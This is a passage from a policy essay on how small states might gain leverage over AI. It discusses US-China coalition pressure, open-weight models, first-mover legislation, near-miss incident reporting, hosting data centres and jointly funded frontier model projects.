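States may also have less room for ambiguity than when Tran wrote. In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the United States was preparing to warn dozens of countries that they couldn't belong to both its coalition and China's. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the draft letter, addressed to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The letter rules out "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations, without naming China. The immediate target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,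 which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has about 20 million people, had joined it and also signed Pax Silica. Reuters couldn't establish whether the United States would send the letter.

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) recommends that governments find a secure place in international production rather than see the matter as a choice of sides. It praises Vietnam for combining a strong domestic company, its own language models and foreign partners. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so a small state would find this harder to afford.

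Small states do have a cheap way to hedge against losing access. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, and many of the best such models are Chinese. A ministry running one on its own computers would have kept it on 12 June, whatever Washington or Beijing decided. The ministry would still need hardware and someone to maintain the model, which might be less capable than the one it replaced. Running its own model protects the ministry's services but gives the government no say over what developers build next.

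### Legislating first

When a government passes the first law on a subject, others may copy it. To show that a small state had this kind of influence, a researcher would need evidence that its rule came first, that a later rule elsewhere had the same distinctive content, and that the drafters of the later rule had used the original.

Singapore comes closest. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and Tran writes that industry groups have adopted it as a template. Tran cites Singapore's own data protection regulator for this, which isn't a neutral source. The evidence that the framework influenced the ASEAN guide is stronger because their headings are identical, but neither document is a law. Tran also notes that Singapore built its framework partly from practices it found elsewhere, so some of what spread through Southeast Asia did not originate in Singapore.

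Estonia and Malta have small, flexible governments with an interest in technology, but the EU AI Act now sets common rules for all members, which leaves the two countries little room to legislate first on the subjects it covers. They can still influence the common text during negotiations, where each has a vote.

The clearest case of copying in this field is the set of matching laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. California's law came first, in 2025, and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California has about 39 million people, far more than a small state, and is home to several of the leading developers. Other legislators had good reason to follow its law, since the companies would have to comply with it anyway. They would not have that reason to follow a small state that legislated first.

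Larger and richer countries don't always legislate first. Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members, and that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for companies that provide AI. None of the four is a small state, however, and draft rules don't yet show how enforcement will work.

A small state could fill some gaps in incident reporting without any power over developers. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues discuss found that neither California's law nor the EU's requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too minor to report, or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the 20 jurisdictions they studied.

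A small state could start by requiring the hospitals, banks and power companies it already regulates to report near misses involving AI. For example, if each of 30 hospitals caught two wrong dosages from the same model in time over a year, no single hospital would be alarmed, but a regulator who received all 60 reports would be. If the rule worked, other governments could copy it and combine their reports. The developer would then face evidence from several countries about a fault in its model, even though no law obliged it to respond.

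### Light rules, cheap energy and data-centre sites

The United Arab Emirates, with just over ten million people, has gone furthest in trading its resources for access to AI. It has cheap electricity and a great deal of public money, and has committed 200 billion dollars to AI infrastructure. In return, it has gained access to advanced models and will host OpenAI's first Stargate data centre outside the United States, with a capacity of one gigawatt. Chatham House calls this alignment "from a position of strength" and regards the country as a valued but dependent partner of the United States.

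Few small states could make the same offer. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours

That is roughly as much electricity as Estonia uses in a year. Norway and Iceland have more power to spare, and Chatham House suggests that Nordic countries could plan data centres together to take advantage of their cool climates. The Gulf states could do the same with their energy.

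The Emirates have gained investment and access, but not obviously influence. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a developer changed its safety practices, or Washington its rules, because the Emirati government asked. The June order also covered Emirati citizens, among other foreigners. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states could end up hosting data centres without gaining any power over how companies govern AI. Saudi Arabia, which is much larger, has kept more options open by building Arabic models while using Huawei's cloud services. That makes it less dependent on the United States and more dependent on China.

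Light rules are an even weaker thing to trade, because any government can offer them. Suppose two small states have an even chance of winning a data centre worth 100 million dollars a year, and both require inspections that cost the operator 10 million. If one drops its inspections, it will probably win. If the other then does the same, both are back to an even chance, but without inspections. Governments already make each other similar promises. The signatories of a joint statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs say they want a "pro-growth regulatory environment", but if they all succeed, none will gain an advantage from it.

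No study seems to have measured whether light rules in one small state lower standards elsewhere. The effect is probably small for research, since a laboratory in California is unlikely to move its staff to the Gulf to avoid an audit. It could be larger for training and running models, which depend more on electricity than on having researchers nearby. If a large training run took place where nobody could inspect it, stricter rules elsewhere would protect people less.

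A government with advanced chips on its territory could also use its position as host to insist on inspecting the site or being told about serious incidents there. It would have to write these conditions into the original contract, because its bargaining power falls once it has built the power station.

### Building advanced AI together

The June order strengthened the case for middle powers to build their own frontier model, one that matches the most capable in the world. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already argued that a group of "AI bridge powers" could build one, and needed to for their security and sovereignty. It also shows that they would start far behind, because the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent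 for everybody else.

Leicht estimates that such a project would cost about 500 billion dollars over four years and expects the cost to rise by about 100 billion with every six months of delay. He has in mind European countries, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Their economies produce over 30 trillion dollars a year, so 125 billion a year would be about 0.4 percent of their output. If every member paid in proportion, Estonia would pay around 170 million dollars a year, which is a lot for Estonia but less than one 700th of the project's cost. Estonia's influence would therefore depend almost entirely on whether members voted by country or by contribution.

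Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen, and his doubts are the strongest objections to it:

- No treasury has a reason to pay, because nobody knows who would buy the model. Brookings adds that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to use.
- The project would need about 3 million advanced chips, which are American designs. Washington would hardly allow their export to build the kind of model it had just kept from foreigners.
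- Its programmers would need AI coding agents to keep up, and the best ones are American too.
- The United States could retaliate on unrelated subjects, such as tariffs or intelligence about the war in Ukraine.

The threat of retaliation weighs most on small states. Estonia borders Russia, and its government would have to want the model very badly to risk American military support. Leicht prefers that allies supply what American AI companies need, but he admits that any plan short of a frontier model is a bet that access will continue. *The Race Worth Winning*, by Leicht and Dean Ball (2026), recommends competing to use frontier AI well in government and the economy. A small state could do that faster than a large one, but only while it had access to the models.

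Brookings proposes a more limited approach called "modular sovereignty". Japan, South Korea and Europe would share large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while each country would control its own applications. They would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where the buyer cares who controls the software. Governments would promise to buy from each other so that companies would have customers from the start.

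This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 American Nvidia chips, so Washington could restrict it as well. European governments also compete over who will host the data centres. The draft American letter's phrase "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover a project like this, even if China were not involved. For small states, the main attraction is the common market. Brookings gives the leading roles to the large economies, but a rule that every member's hospitals buy from the group would open those hospitals to a company in Latvia as much as to one in Germany.

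Small projects are easier to join. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan suggest in *AI Multilateralism* that a few middle powers could jointly own computing power, data and models, starting within 36 months with trials in energy trading, nature valuation and biosecurity monitoring. An example from a small state is Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how laboratories and cloud providers in several countries pooled computing power to make it available. Apertus gives its users a model that no foreign government can switch off, but it is too far behind the most capable models to put pressure on the leading developers.

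Another proposal is to stop the race instead of joining it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition against developing AI that far surpasses people. The two would be the first members of its governing council and could add states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". Most small states would have neither, though one that hosted a large cluster of chips might qualify because the two powers would have to know what was running there. They could also demand the right to inspect the cluster without offering the host a seat.
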